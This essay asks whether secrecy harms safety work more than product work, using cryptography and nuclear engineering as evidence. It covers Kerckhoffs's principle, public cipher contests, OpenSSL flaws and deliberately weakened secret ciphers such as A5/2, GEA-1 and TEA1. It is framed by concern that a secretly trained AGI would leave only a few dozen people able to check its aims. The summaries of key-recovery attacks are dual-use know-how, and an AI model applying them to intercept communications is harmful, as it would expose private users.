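# Secrecy and the safety record in cryptography and nuclear engineering

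## What is the claim about secrecy and safety, and how can it be tested?

Cryptography is the making of ciphers that keep messages private. Nuclear engineering is the design of reactors and weapons that release energy by splitting atoms. The two fields share little technical content, but governments ran large parts of both in secret for much of the twentieth century. Other parts developed openly, with academics publishing ciphers for anyone to attack and some regulators publishing reports on reactor faults. Both fields therefore have secret and open projects to compare, and mistakes in either can do serious harm.

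The historical claim is that secrecy damages safety work more than it damages product work. Safety work means finding and fixing the ways a system can cause harm or be defeated, which cryptographers call security analysis. Product work means making the system do its intended job, whether the system is a bomb, a power station or a phone network. Almost everyone would accept the weaker claim that secrecy slows all work, since people who can't talk to each other repeat each other's mistakes and wait longer for answers. A secret programme that took a third longer both to deliver its weapon and to find its safety faults would support the weaker claim but count against the stronger one.

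People now ask this question about artificial intelligence because a company might train AGI, a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, and keep it secret for months. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) forecasts that only a few dozen people would then be judging whether the system pursues the aims its developers intend. If the comparative claim holds, such secrecy would weaken the check on the system more than it slowed its development.

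### Ciphers and reactors in brief

A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message into gibberish and back again, and a key is the secret value that sets the procedure for particular users. In *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) compares the cipher to the lock on a front door. A typical lock has four metal pins, each with ten possible positions, which makes 10,000 possible keys. A computer key is made of bits, each either 0 or 1, and every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. With 40 bits there are about a trillion, and with 128 bits the number has 39 digits. If a flaw in the cipher, or in the way somebody chooses the keys, lets an attacker skip most of them, then the effective key length (the number of bits the attacker must really search) is smaller than the advertised one. Similarly, a four-digit cash card PIN should have 10,000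 possible values, but Ross Anderson, in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), found that some banks had reduced the number to far fewer. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat ciphers, whether or not by such shortcuts.

A reactor runs on a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases heat and two or three more neutrons, and some of those split other nuclei. Power holds steady when, on average, one neutron from each split causes another split, and it rises when the average is above one. Coolant, usually water, carries the heat away to make steam for the turbines. Control rods absorb neutrons, so operators push them in to lower the power and draw them out to raise it. In an emergency shutdown, or scram, all the rods go in together as fast as the machinery allows. That should stop the chain reaction, but the fragments of split atoms keep decaying and at first produce heat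 equal to several per cent of full power, so a core that loses its coolant can melt even after a successful shutdown.

### Why safety work might suffer more

Even in the most secret laboratory, everyone on a project knows at once if a bomb doesn't explode or a phone doesn't connect. But a weak cipher can appear to work normally. *Security Research and the Future*, a magazine article from 2000, gives the example of a programmer who adds encryption to a word processor, encrypts some documents, sees gibberish, then decrypts them and gets the originals back. Every test has passed, but the programmer still doesn't know whether a spy could read the files. Schneier (1997) goes further in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, claiming that no amount of general trial use will reveal a security flaw. That is a little strong, since users occasionally find flaws by accident, but ordinary use is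 a poor test of security. An unstable reactor can likewise supply electricity for years before an unusual set of conditions exposes the fault, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986.

People tend to discover product faults through normal operation and safety faults by looking for them. Secrecy reduces the number of people who can look. There are exceptions, such as a missile that fails only in extreme cold, which is a hidden product fault, or a reactor that leaks on its first day, which is an obvious safety fault. The claim depends on hidden faults making up a larger share of safety work than of product work. This seems very plausible for ciphers and reactors but would need checking in other fields.

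Adding reviewers can greatly reduce the chance that a flaw goes unnoticed. If each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of seeing a particular flaw, the chance that all n reviewers miss it is 0.95^n, which is about 60% for ten reviewers and 0.6% for a hundred. Under these assumptions, a secret project with ten reviewers is about a hundred times as likely to miss the flaw as an open project with a hundred equally able ones.

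Independence is the weak point in that calculation. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for the same simple anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it with each other. They then ran the programs on a million random test cases. Every program succeeded on more than 99% of the cases, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from the individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student allowed for an angle of zero but not one of 180 degrees.

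These students were writing programs rather than reviewing them, so the result applies to review only by analogy. Still, a part of a problem that causes one competent person to make a mistake is likely to do the same to the next, and differences in difficulty alone are enough to invalidate the reviewer calculation. Suppose half of all flaws are fairly visible, with a 9% chance of detection per reviewer, and the other half are obscure, with a 1% chance. The average is still 5%. Ten reviewers now miss a flaw about 65% of the time, only slightly more often than before, but a hundred miss it about 18% of the time, roughly thirty times the earlier figure, and almost all the flaws they miss are obscure.

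Medical journals provide some direct evidence of how well reviewers find errors. The *British Medical Journal* sent 607 peer reviewers reports of trials into which it had inserted nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that they found 2.6 of the nine on average. According to the study's abstract, quoted on the economist Chris Blattman's blog, over 60% of reviewers caught biased randomisation, about twice the average rate for the nine errors, and training made little difference to the number of errors found.

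A large group of similar people is much less useful than its size suggests, and one person who looks in an unusual way may be very useful. Outside scrutiny, which is examination by people who neither built the system nor answer to those who did, is therefore valuable for more than the extra numbers it brings. Anderson writes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005) that evaluators paid by the vendor are often nowhere near as good at finding flaws as competitors or students seeking glory.

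Yet the main result of that paper counts against the claim, because attackers are outsiders too and an open design also helps them. Anderson starts from models of software testing in which testers find the easy bugs first and the others more and more slowly. After t hours of testing, the chance of a security failure in the next hour is roughly K/t, where K reflects how good the code was to begin with. If closing the system makes every bug λ times harder to find, the defenders' t hours of testing achieve only what t/λ hours would have achieved in the open system. That alone would raise the chance of failure to λK/t, but attackers also find bugs λ times more slowly, so the two factors cancel and the chance is K/t again. If real systems worked like this, design secrecy would do no net harm to security, and the comparative claim would fail for ciphers even without any measurement of product work.

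Anderson's proof assumes many independent bugs, random discovery and immediate repair. He offers it as a way to find out which departures from those assumptions matter, not as a conclusion that openness never does. In one study he cites, IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time someone reported them, so immediate repair is a generous assumption. Independence also failed for the processors that protect PINs at cash machines. Few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many others followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. On one reading, obscurity had left serious flaws in place for two decades, but it may also have kept thieves from finding them during that time.

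Sabotage aside, a reactor has no equivalent of the security programmer's opponent, whom Schneier describes in *Security in the Real World* as someone who repeatedly makes exactly the wrong thing fail at exactly the wrong time. The rare conditions that cause accidents arise by chance, at the same rate whether the design is public or secret. Secrecy then hinders only the defenders, so only one of the two λs remains and the risk is λK/t. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software. If a similar value held for reactor design, which is very uncertain, secrecy would multiply the accident rate by the same factor. The claim should therefore be easier to sustain for accidents than for attacks.

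### Kinds of secrecy

"Secrecy" covers several practices, and there is no reason to expect them all to do the same damage. Design secrecy means withholding how a system works, such as the steps of a cipher or the physics of a reactor core. It excludes people who might find a flaw before the flaw hurts anyone. Anderson's equivalence result concerns this kind of secrecy.

Incident secrecy means withholding information about what went wrong in use. When an airliner crashes, the airline, manufacturer, insurer, pilots' union and aviation authority all send experts to the inquiry, and flying instructors pass on the findings. Cipher designers had almost nothing comparable, because their main customers were government agencies that kept their mistakes secret. Anderson compares them to aircraft engineers who could read accident reports only for piston-engined aircraft, because the cause of every jet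 crash was a state secret. He turned to cash machines because some information about them was available, and found that most of the fraud came from implementation errors and bad management, while the equipment makers had concentrated on sophisticated technical attacks.

Compartmentation divides knowledge inside an organisation so that people learn only what their job requires. A project can employ excellent people and still have nobody who sees how two of its parts behave together. This gap is serious because, as Knight and Leveson note, many of the faults in a large system lie in the connections between components.

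Commercial confidentiality is secrecy that a firm practises to protect its profits or reputation. Like state secrecy, it can include withholding designs, hiding incidents and dividing up staff. The two differ mainly in who imposes them and how well they work. Commercial confidentiality sometimes works badly, even when a court supports it. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against any reporting of the cash-machine vulnerabilities that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial, but the three had published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and readers downloaded the technical report over 110,000 times. A court can also make a supplier hand its design notes and source code to hostile experts, a risk that a weapons laboratory does not usually face.

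### What a fair test needs

A long list of secret projects with bad safety records wouldn't establish the claim, because their product work may have suffered just as much. A fair test needs to compare safety work and product work done under the same secrecy. Product work is fairly easy to measure by whether the product worked, how late it was, and how much it cost compared with an open rival. Safety work can be measured by how many serious flaws insiders caught before use, how long known flaws went unrepaired, and whether news of a precursor (an earlier, milder event that showed the fault behind a later accident) reached the people who needed it. Accident counts alone are a poor measure, since a badly designed plant can, by luck, run for years without an accident.

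Other causes also need attention, most obviously money. American regulations required banks to refund disputed cash-machine withdrawals unless they could prove fraud by the customer, and Anderson credits this with encouraging better security technology. When British customers complained, their banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a relative had robbed them. Attributing every difference between the two countries to secrecy would overlook who paid for the mistakes. Managers who care little about safety may also choose secrecy to hide the results, in which case the secrecy is partly a symptom of their indifference.

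The hardest problem is selection bias. The public record mostly omits secret ciphers that nobody broke and secret plants that ran without trouble. It also omits failures that nobody discovered, or that only an enemy discovered, since an eavesdropper who can read a cipher has every reason to keep quiet. The missing successes make secrecy look worse than it was and the missing failures make it look better, and we can't tell from the public record whether more successes or failures are missing.

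British cash machines give some idea of how large such a gap can be. In June 1992 a Treasury minister claimed that errors affected at most two of the three million transactions made each day, or one in 1.5 million. A lawsuit pushed the figure to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000, which is about 44 times the original rate. Anderson's best guess was 1 in 10,000. Some of the evidence had never existed in usable form, because there were no central records of complaints from which to monitor the pattern of fraud. Evidence from litigation is also biased, because people sue over things that went wrong. The most informative archives and inquiries reveal a whole programme, including the parts that gave no trouble.

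## Why do cryptographers publish their designs?

Anyone, including criminals and foreign spies, can download a full description of the ciphers that protect ordinary internet traffic. The practice of publishing ciphers goes back to an argument about French army telegrams. In 1883 the army enciphered its messages with a code dictionary, a book that turned words and syllables into numbers, and it had to keep every copy secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, thought this need for secrecy was the main defect of French military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire*, he listed six requirements for a better system. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This requirement has become Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except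 the key.

### A method leaks, and a key is easier to replace

Kerckhoffs's main reason was the practical risk of capture. If many officers carry the tables or the machine, the enemy might seize a set in any engagement, even if no clerk is corrupt. His historical survey describes how, during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

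Secrecy also made the cipher less useful. An army that has to keep its method secret can give it to only a few people, and Kerckhoffs complained that this more or less restricted enciphered messages to commanders-in-chief. That is harm to product work, so this part of his argument doesn't support the claim that secrecy harms safety work more.

Another argument for publishing is that recovering from a leak is easier when only the key is secret, because users can choose a new key instead of replacing the whole system. A cipher may be used in millions of devices for decades, and according to course notes from Rutgers University, replacing it requires new hardware, software and standards. Petitcolas (2023) argues more generally in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* that any secret could cause a system to break, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

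Kerckhoffs was less confident about replacing keys than modern accounts suggest. He required a changeable key but called the ability to change it "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage, because an army couldn't count on doing so during a long campaign. Some officers had argued that a weak cipher was good enough, since orders mattered for only three or four hours and the army could always change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay important for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And once the enemy has solved one message, they can immediately read every other message in the same key. He accepted that a few people exchanging letters for a short time could get by with all sorts of ingenious arrangements, but his requirements were for a system that many people would use indefinitely.

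The American mathematician Claude Shannon built a mathematical theory on the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), whose material first appeared in a confidential report. Cryptographers often shorten the assumption to "the enemy knows the system", or Shannon's maxim. Shannon considered the objection that codebreakers often don't know what system they are facing. One of his answers was that uncertainty about the method can count as part of the key. If the enemy thinks three types of cipher are equally likely, the choice among them in effect adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits to the key. Even a thousand equally plausible designs would add only about ten bits, and the designer could get the same benefit by making the key ten bits longer.

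That calculation doesn't cover an entirely new design, because the enemy can't assign it a probability. For this case Shannon relied on his other answer, that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because the enemy will probably discover the design eventually.

Kerckhoffs's principle does not require anyone to publish a design. An agency can keep its cipher secret and still follow the principle, as long as the cipher would remain secure if its design were stolen.

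### The case for public review

The usual modern argument for publishing a design is that outsiders will find flaws the designers missed. This argument mostly came after Kerckhoffs, and his second requirement doesn't depend on it, although his article contains some of it. He blamed the army's faith in bad ciphers partly on the lack of serious work on codebreaking. He reports that during the Russo-Turkish war, the war ministry received an enciphered dispatch while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the officer solved it in a few hours. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, read the article as passionate advocacy for publishing attacks. Kerckhoffs also wanted the ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly. But he expected the benefit to come from officers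 who understood codebreaking and so made fewer blunders when using good ciphers, rather than from outsiders improving the ciphers.

Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, claim that open analysis has repeatedly exposed weaknesses that a cipher's designers had not thought of, and so has led to better ciphers. They add that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. Some hackers gain status by sharing the holes they find, so the knowledge spreads quickly among attackers, while professionals who keep quiet leave other defenders ignorant. Their example is a weakness in the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, that attackers could learn about long before most defenders did. They think this probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection for it.

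The document is a short draft that expired after six months, and it asserts the historical pattern with little evidence. It also quotes Kerckhoffs's second requirement in support, but that sentence is about theft by an enemy, not review.

Shannon's theory gives a better reason to want reviewers. He defined perfect secrecy to mean that an intercepted message leaves the enemy as uncertain about its contents as before, and he proved that this requires as many possible keys as there are possible messages. In practice, the key must be as long as everything the users want to send. Nearly all ciphers instead use a short key and rely on how much work it takes to find. Nobody has proved that any such cipher has no shortcut. The evidence for its security is that capable people have tried and failed to break it, and the owner of a secret cipher can get that evidence only from its own staff and contractors.

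### How a public contest works

The best-known attempt to gather such evidence on purpose is the contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran from 1997 to 2001. The existing standard, DES, used 56-bit keys, and in 1997 volunteers with thousands of computers found one after trying keys for 96 days. The government had already offered a classified cipher called SKIPJACK and asked five outside experts to vouch for it. Smid (2021), who was responsible for the AES work at NIST, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that their favourable report persuaded few people. Smid acknowledges that NIST opened the AES process partly to win acceptance. The agency also had no money for outside research, and a contest with official approval as the prize was a cheap way to get some.

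NIST announced the Advanced Encryption Standard project in January 1997, settled the criteria through public comments and a workshop that April, and issued the formal call for ciphers in September. Entrants had to publish their ciphers and let anyone in the world use the winner without royalties, and each cipher had to support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. In August 1998 NIST presented 15 candidates from around the world and invited everyone to attack them.

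By the time the first round closed in April 1999, NIST had received 28 papers and 56 sets of public comments. *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists major attacks on five of the 15 candidates. In the Hasty Pudding Cipher, one 128-bit key in every 256 had about a billion (2^30) equivalent keys, which reduced an attacker's search for such a key from 2^128 possibilities to about 2^98. Analysts claimed that another candidate, DEAL, was no more secure with a 192-bit key than with a 128-bit one. An attacker could break LOKI97 by collecting about 2^56 blocks of text together with their encrypted versions. That is roughly a million terabytes, so the attack was impractical, but cryptographers take such results as a warning that better attacks may follow.

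Analysts also attacked weakened versions of the stronger candidates. These ciphers scramble their input in repeated rounds, and fewer rounds are easier to undo. If a cipher needs ten rounds to resist the known attacks and has twelve, its security margin is 20%. Serpent's designers used twice as many rounds as they believed necessary, accepting a slower cipher. Estimates of the margin are rough because they depend on how hard people have tried to break the cipher and how good the known attacks are.

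Even in a well-run contest with a fixed list of 15 ciphers, volunteers did not study every candidate equally hard. Nechvatal and colleagues acknowledge that NIST received no comments on the security of some candidates, which was one reason its team gave up on ranking the candidates numerically. A cipher without a published attack might have been strong, or few people might have tried to break it.

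NIST chose five finalists, eliminating candidates first on security. Schneier had co-designed one finalist, Twofish, and Anderson had co-designed another, Serpent, so some of the people best able to find flaws were also competing against the designs they examined. A second round of public analysis ran until May 2000. That October, NIST picked Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. First-round reviewers had found no significant weakness in it, and it ran quickly on every platform they considered while using little memory. After another period of public comment, NIST published the standard on 26 November 2001. By 2020, its programme had validated more than 5,700 implementations, according to NIST's *AES Development*.

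The public competition to replace DES took almost five years, which delayed product work. In July 1998, a month before the first round began, a purpose-built machine recovered a DES key in 56 hours. A small secret committee could probably have produced a replacement sooner, though judging by SKIPJACK, fewer people would have trusted it.

### Two flaws that took more than a decade to find

NIST later ran a similar contest for cryptography that could resist quantum computers, which would break the public-key methods now in common use. Rainbow, a digital signature scheme that its designers had first published in 2005, reached the final group. In 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens found a way to recover a user's secret key, described in IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop*. The attack was practical against Rainbow's lowest security level, and the maintainers of liboqs,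 a library of quantum-resistant schemes, then removed that level from their code.

SIKE, a way for two people to agree on a shared key over a public line, failed even more dramatically. It relied on an older protocol called SIDH. Each person takes a secret route through an enormous network of mathematical objects called elliptic curves and announces where it ended. Each also announces where the route carried certain agreed points, which the other person needs to calculate the shared key. Castryck and Decru (2022) showed in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* that an attacker can work out the secret route from these extra points.

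An account called Doge Protocol (2022) posted the news on NIST's public forum on 30 July 2022, the day the paper arrived. The first version of the attack broke SIKE's smallest proposed setting in about 62 minutes on a single processor core, and The Register reported that the processor was an Intel Xeon released in 2013. Larger keys didn't help much. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, put the time for the three larger settings at about 2, 8 and 20 hours. Castryck and Decru later cut the 62 minutes to about ten.

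In their conference presentation of the attack, Castryck and Decru (2023) dated SIDH to 2011, so it had been public for 11 years when the attack appeared. NIST had advanced SIKE to the fourth round of the contest 25 days earlier, on 5 July 2022. Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a smaller version of SIKE, and Sutherland reported that the new code did so in under five minutes.

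The contest worked in both cases, because the schemes were broken before they came into wide use. But public review was very slow. The attack on SIKE used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, and nobody publicly connected it to SIDH until 11 years after SIDH appeared. A second team also found the attack. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* describes that discovery as independent, but notes that one of the paper's authors had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project that used similar ideas. A single specialist in the right branch of geometry could have found the attack sooner. A secret project would have been much less likely to employ that specialist, but even a design that has been public for ten years may not have been examined thoroughly in that time. A foreign agency could also have found either flaw earlier and said nothing.

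### Published code that few people checked

The contests examined ciphers on paper, not the programs that people run. According to the Rutgers University notes, most real failures of encrypted systems have nothing to do with the cipher. Two of the worst occurred in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a large share of the world's web servers used and whose source code anyone could read.

In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a free operating system, removed a line from OpenSSL because a testing tool had flagged it. The change removed almost all the randomness that OpenSSL used to create keys. The only variation left came from the process number, which the computer assigns to each running program and which normally had at most 32,768 values. For a given type of machine and key, an attacker had to try only about that many candidates, even if the key was 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. The keys looked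 and worked normally. The fault lasted from September 2006 until May 2008, although the code was public throughout. The maintainer had asked about the change on an OpenSSL mailing list beforehand, and nobody there stopped him.

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, lasted slightly longer. OpenSSL 1.0.1, released in March 2012, included a feature that let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. The sender also stated the message's length, but the program didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to the message in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found the flaw separately, and OpenSSL released a repair in April 2014, just over two years after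 the faulty release. A competent programmer who read those lines with suspicion had a good chance of seeing the mistake, but OpenSSL had very few paid developers, and most of the companies that depended on it seem to have assumed that somebody else was reading the code.

These cases are strong evidence that openness is not enough. Publication lets outsiders examine code and check repairs, but they still need time, money and a reason to choose one piece of code over another. The AES contest had a short list of targets, a deadline, and an audience of experts who would admire a successful attack, whereas a routine change to OpenSSL had none of these. A secret program with three diligent reviewers could easily be safer than a public one with none, so a fair comparison between open and secret projects has to count the people who actually reviewed them.

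### When secrecy is a useful extra layer

Defenders of secret designs reasonably reply that if a good cipher's design is also secret, an attacker has to discover the design as well as the key. Shannon's calculation suggests that the added difficulty is often small, but working out an unfamiliar design from intercepted messages can take years.

Most cryptographers don't object to keeping a cipher's design secret if the cipher would remain secure after the secret got out. Bellovin, one of the two authors who called obscurity dangerous, has said that designers should assume the first unit of any new cipher machine goes straight to the Kremlin. A designer who follows that rule can still try to keep the machine away from the Kremlin. In CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, the computer scientist Gene Spafford takes some of the blame for spreading the slogan "no security through obscurity". He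 traces it to Kerckhoffs's narrower point that a cipher is poor if its strength depends on a secret algorithm.

Cryptographers also accept short periods of secrecy about particular flaws. Bellovin and Bush endorse warning a manufacturer shortly before the public learns of a flaw, so that it can prepare and test a repair. Unlike permanent secrecy about incidents, this secrecy is temporary, and the people who can fix the flaw are told first.

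The extra layer of secrecy deprives the owner of outside reviewers, and how much that matters depends on the owner's own staff. The US National Security Agency employs so many cryptanalysts that it can make up for much of this loss, but a telephone company or a maker of DVD players usually can't. Secrecy protected the ciphers that those industries adopted for between a few years and a decade before outsiders reconstructed and broke them.

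## What happened to ciphers that were kept secret?

A secret cipher may be weak because its designers made a mistake that nobody with access noticed, or because they weakened it on purpose and relied on secrecy to hide the weakness. Both harm users, but only an unnoticed mistake is an example of safety work failing for lack of reviewers, since designers who weaken a cipher deliberately may have analysed it very well. Phone networks, travel cards and police radios provide examples of both kinds, and several of the best-known failures were almost certainly deliberate.

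### Weaknesses that secrecy concealed

GSM, the second-generation mobile phone system, launched in the early 1990s and used a cipher called A5/1 to encrypt the radio link between the phone and the base station. Export rules restricted A5/1, so as GSM spread beyond Europe its designers added a weaker cipher, A5/2. Manufacturers could see either design only under a non-disclosure agreement. In 1999 Marc Briceno worked out both designs from an ordinary phone, and Briceno, Goldberg and Wagner (1999) published code for them in *A pedagogical implementation of the GSM A5/1 and A5/2*. The three had claimed earlier, in an announcement quoted in *A5/1 Crack* (Young, 1999), that the GSM industry admitted intelligence agencies had designed A5/2 to be insecure.

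Goldberg, Wagner and Lucky Green broke A5/2 as soon as they had the design, but their attack required knowing something about the contents of two fragments of a call about six seconds apart. *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2008) describes a much more practical attack, first presented in 2003. A5/2 has four registers, which are rows of bits that shift along one place at a time, and the fourth controls when the other three move. One of the fourth register's 17 bits always starts as 1, so that register has only 2^16, or 65,536, possible starting states. If the attacker guesses the right one, the rest of the cipher reduces to equations that a computer can solve quickly. GSM phones also add error-correcting bits before they encrypt, which puts predictable patterns into every message, so the attacker doesn't need to know any of the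 conversation. A personal computer found the key in under a second from a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call.

A5/2 also endangered people whose networks never used it, because a GSM phone used the same key whichever cipher it was running. An attacker could record a call encrypted with A5/1, later use a fake base station to make the phone switch to A5/2, recover the key and decrypt the recording. Barkan and colleagues point out that the attack could take place years after the call. After this research, the GSM Association, the industry's trade body, began working to remove A5/2 from handsets.

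The designers of GEA-1, a cipher for early mobile internet traffic, hid its weakness more carefully. A committee of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) produced it in 1998, with six participating organisations and a budget of 429 working days. The cipher had to use a 64-bit key and be "generally exportable". Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the design from an anonymous source and reported in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021) that it provided only 40 bits of security. GEA-1 fills three registers, of 31, 32 and 33 bits, from a single 64-bit string. The 31-bit and 33-bit registers should together have 2^64 possible starting states, but the filling procedure allows only 2^40, about one in 17 million. An attacker can try them all using a 44.5 GiB table prepared in advance.

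To see whether this could be an accident, Beierle and colleagues tried a million random choices for the internal wiring of those two registers. None came close to losing 24 bits. Amzaleg and Dinur (2022), in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, also presume that the designers hid the weakness intentionally. Nobody from the committee seems to have confirmed this. A French decree of the same year did use the same figure, though not for exports. It let people use and import a cipher without authorisation if an attacker could find the key in 2^40 trials.

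Most of the world's police forces now use TETRA, a radio system that ETSI developed in the 1990s. It has four ciphers. TEA1 is for commercial customers such as railways, pipelines and power companies, though some police forces and armies outside Europe also use it. European emergency services use TEA2, and those elsewhere can use TEA3 with an export licence. TEA4 is hardly used. In *All cops are broadcasting* (2023), Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels describe how they extracted TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3 from a Motorola radio and its software. They found that TEA1, which ETSI advertised with an 80-bit key, reduces that key to 32 bits before using it.

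Removing 48 bits divides the number of possible keys by 2^48, or about 280 trillion, which leaves 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. The researchers' laptop found the right one in less than a minute. At 4.3 billion keys a minute, searching all the 80-bit keys would take more than 500 million years.

Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI body responsible for TETRA, defended the cipher in Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He rejected the word "backdoor" and said that TEA1 wouldn't have been exportable with a full 80 bits of strength. He also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. The claim about 32 bits is hard to believe, because the machine that found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours in 1998 was searching a space 2^24 times larger. Similar hardware built for TEA1 would have needed about a hundredth of a second, or about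 12 seconds if it had been a thousand times slower.

Secrecy kept the weakness even from people working on TETRA. Murgatroyd said the project didn't learn about the shorter key until the committee that designed the ciphers, which included members from governments, delivered the software. Radio manufacturers then knew about it, and an ETSI spokeswoman told Zetter that they could have advised their customers, but a power company buying radios had no way to check for itself.

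Murgatroyd advised users who needed high security to add end-to-end encryption, which protects a message all the way from one radio to another. In August 2025 Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels reported that one such product cut its 128-bit key to 56 bits. Customers who bought this extra layer because they doubted the radios' existing encryption could have ended up with a key no longer than the one DES used in the 1970s.

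### Mistakes that nobody found

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card used to open doors and pay fares. Its manufacturer, NXP, had sold about a billion by 2008, including cards for public transport in the Netherlands and London, according to Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008). NXP kept the cipher, Crypto1, secret. Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz recovered much of it by photographing the chip's circuits under a microscope, and researchers at Radboud worked out the cipher and how cards and readers identify each other.

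A MIFARE Classic card and its reader exchange random numbers so that an eavesdropper can't replay an old conversation. In *A Practical Attack on the MIFARE Classic*, de Koning Gans, Hoepman and Garcia (2008) found the random-number generator weak enough to let them recover secret information from the card's memory. Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008) then attacked the cipher itself in *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*. After one or two attempts to log in to a genuine reader, they could calculate the secret key in less than a second on ordinary hardware, which let them clone cards.

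NXP went to court to stop publication of this second paper. In July 2008 a Dutch judge refused to block it, reasoning that any damage to NXP would come from selling a flawed chip and not from the article describing it.

There is no sign that anyone wanted travel cards to be easy to clone, so MIFARE is the clearest case of a lack of reviewers harming a design. NXP's engineers may have known about some of the weaknesses and accepted them to keep the chip cheap, and they obviously chose the 48-bit key. But saving money doesn't explain why an attacker can calculate the key almost instantly, and an experienced outsider would probably have objected.

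COMP128, the procedure that many GSM operators used to check that a phone belonged to a paying customer, was also secret until Briceno, Goldberg and Wagner reconstructed it in 1998. They showed that an attacker with a fake base station could send a phone about 131,000 chosen challenges in a few hours, recover the customer's permanent key and clone the phone. An intelligence agency might have wanted weak encryption of calls, but operators had good reason to want COMP128 to be strong, because cloning costs them money.

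A5/1 fits neither group. In *Attacking phone privacy*, Nohl (2010) broke it with two graphics cards and two terabytes of precomputed tables, finding a key in about five seconds with a success rate of almost 90%. His attack depends mainly on the size of the key. GSM runs the cipher 100 times before use, which shrinks the number of possible internal states to 15% of the original and the effective length from 64 bits to about 61. Nohl wrote that the known mathematical shortcuts didn't apply to A5/1 as GSM used it. GSM's designers had aimed only to make a mobile call as private as a landline call, when governments disliked strong civilian encryption. More reviewers would have told them that 64 bits wouldn't last, but they presumably knew that already.

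Green (1999), in *A5/1 FAQ*, reported that every GSM key generator his group had examined set the last ten bits of the key to zero, leaving 54 effective bits. He blamed intelligence agencies for weakening GSM, but a lazy implementation that everybody copied would have produced the same result.

| Cipher | Years in secret use | Advertised key | Effective key | Who broke it | Owner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
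| A5/1 | Early 1990s to 1999 | 64 bits | About 61 bits, or 54 with ten zeros | Several academic teams from 1997; Nohl in practice | Published a stronger cipher, A5/3, in 2002, but no major operator had adopted it by 2010 |
| A5/2 | 1990s to 1999 | 64 bits | About 16 bits, plus some algebra | Goldberg, Wagner and Green, 1999; Barkan and colleagues, 2003 | Began removing it from handsets |
| GEA-1 | 1998 to 2011; full design public in 2021 | 64 bits | 40 bits | Nohl and Melette, 2011; Beierle and colleagues, 2021 | Banned it from phones in 2013; added certification tests in 2021 |
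| MIFARE Classic (Crypto1) | Mid-1990s to 2008 | 48 bits | No simple figure; key found in under a second | Nohl and Plötz; Garcia and colleagues, 2008 | Sued to stop publication and lost |
| TEA1 | Mid-1990s to 2023 | 80 bits | 32 bits | Meijer and colleagues, 2023 | Issued new secret ciphers, then agreed to publish old and new |

Some of the five TETRA flaws were in documents that anyone could read. Schneier (2025), in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, repeats an account in which all five remained unknown because the ciphers were secret. That is right about TEA1, but Murgatroyd told Zetter that the other flaws were all in the protocol, the rules for how radios and base stations talk to each other, which ETSI had published. One of them let an attacker with a fake base station decrypt messages whichever cipher the radio used. Murgatroyd said that ETSI hadn't really been aware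 of three of the vulnerabilities.

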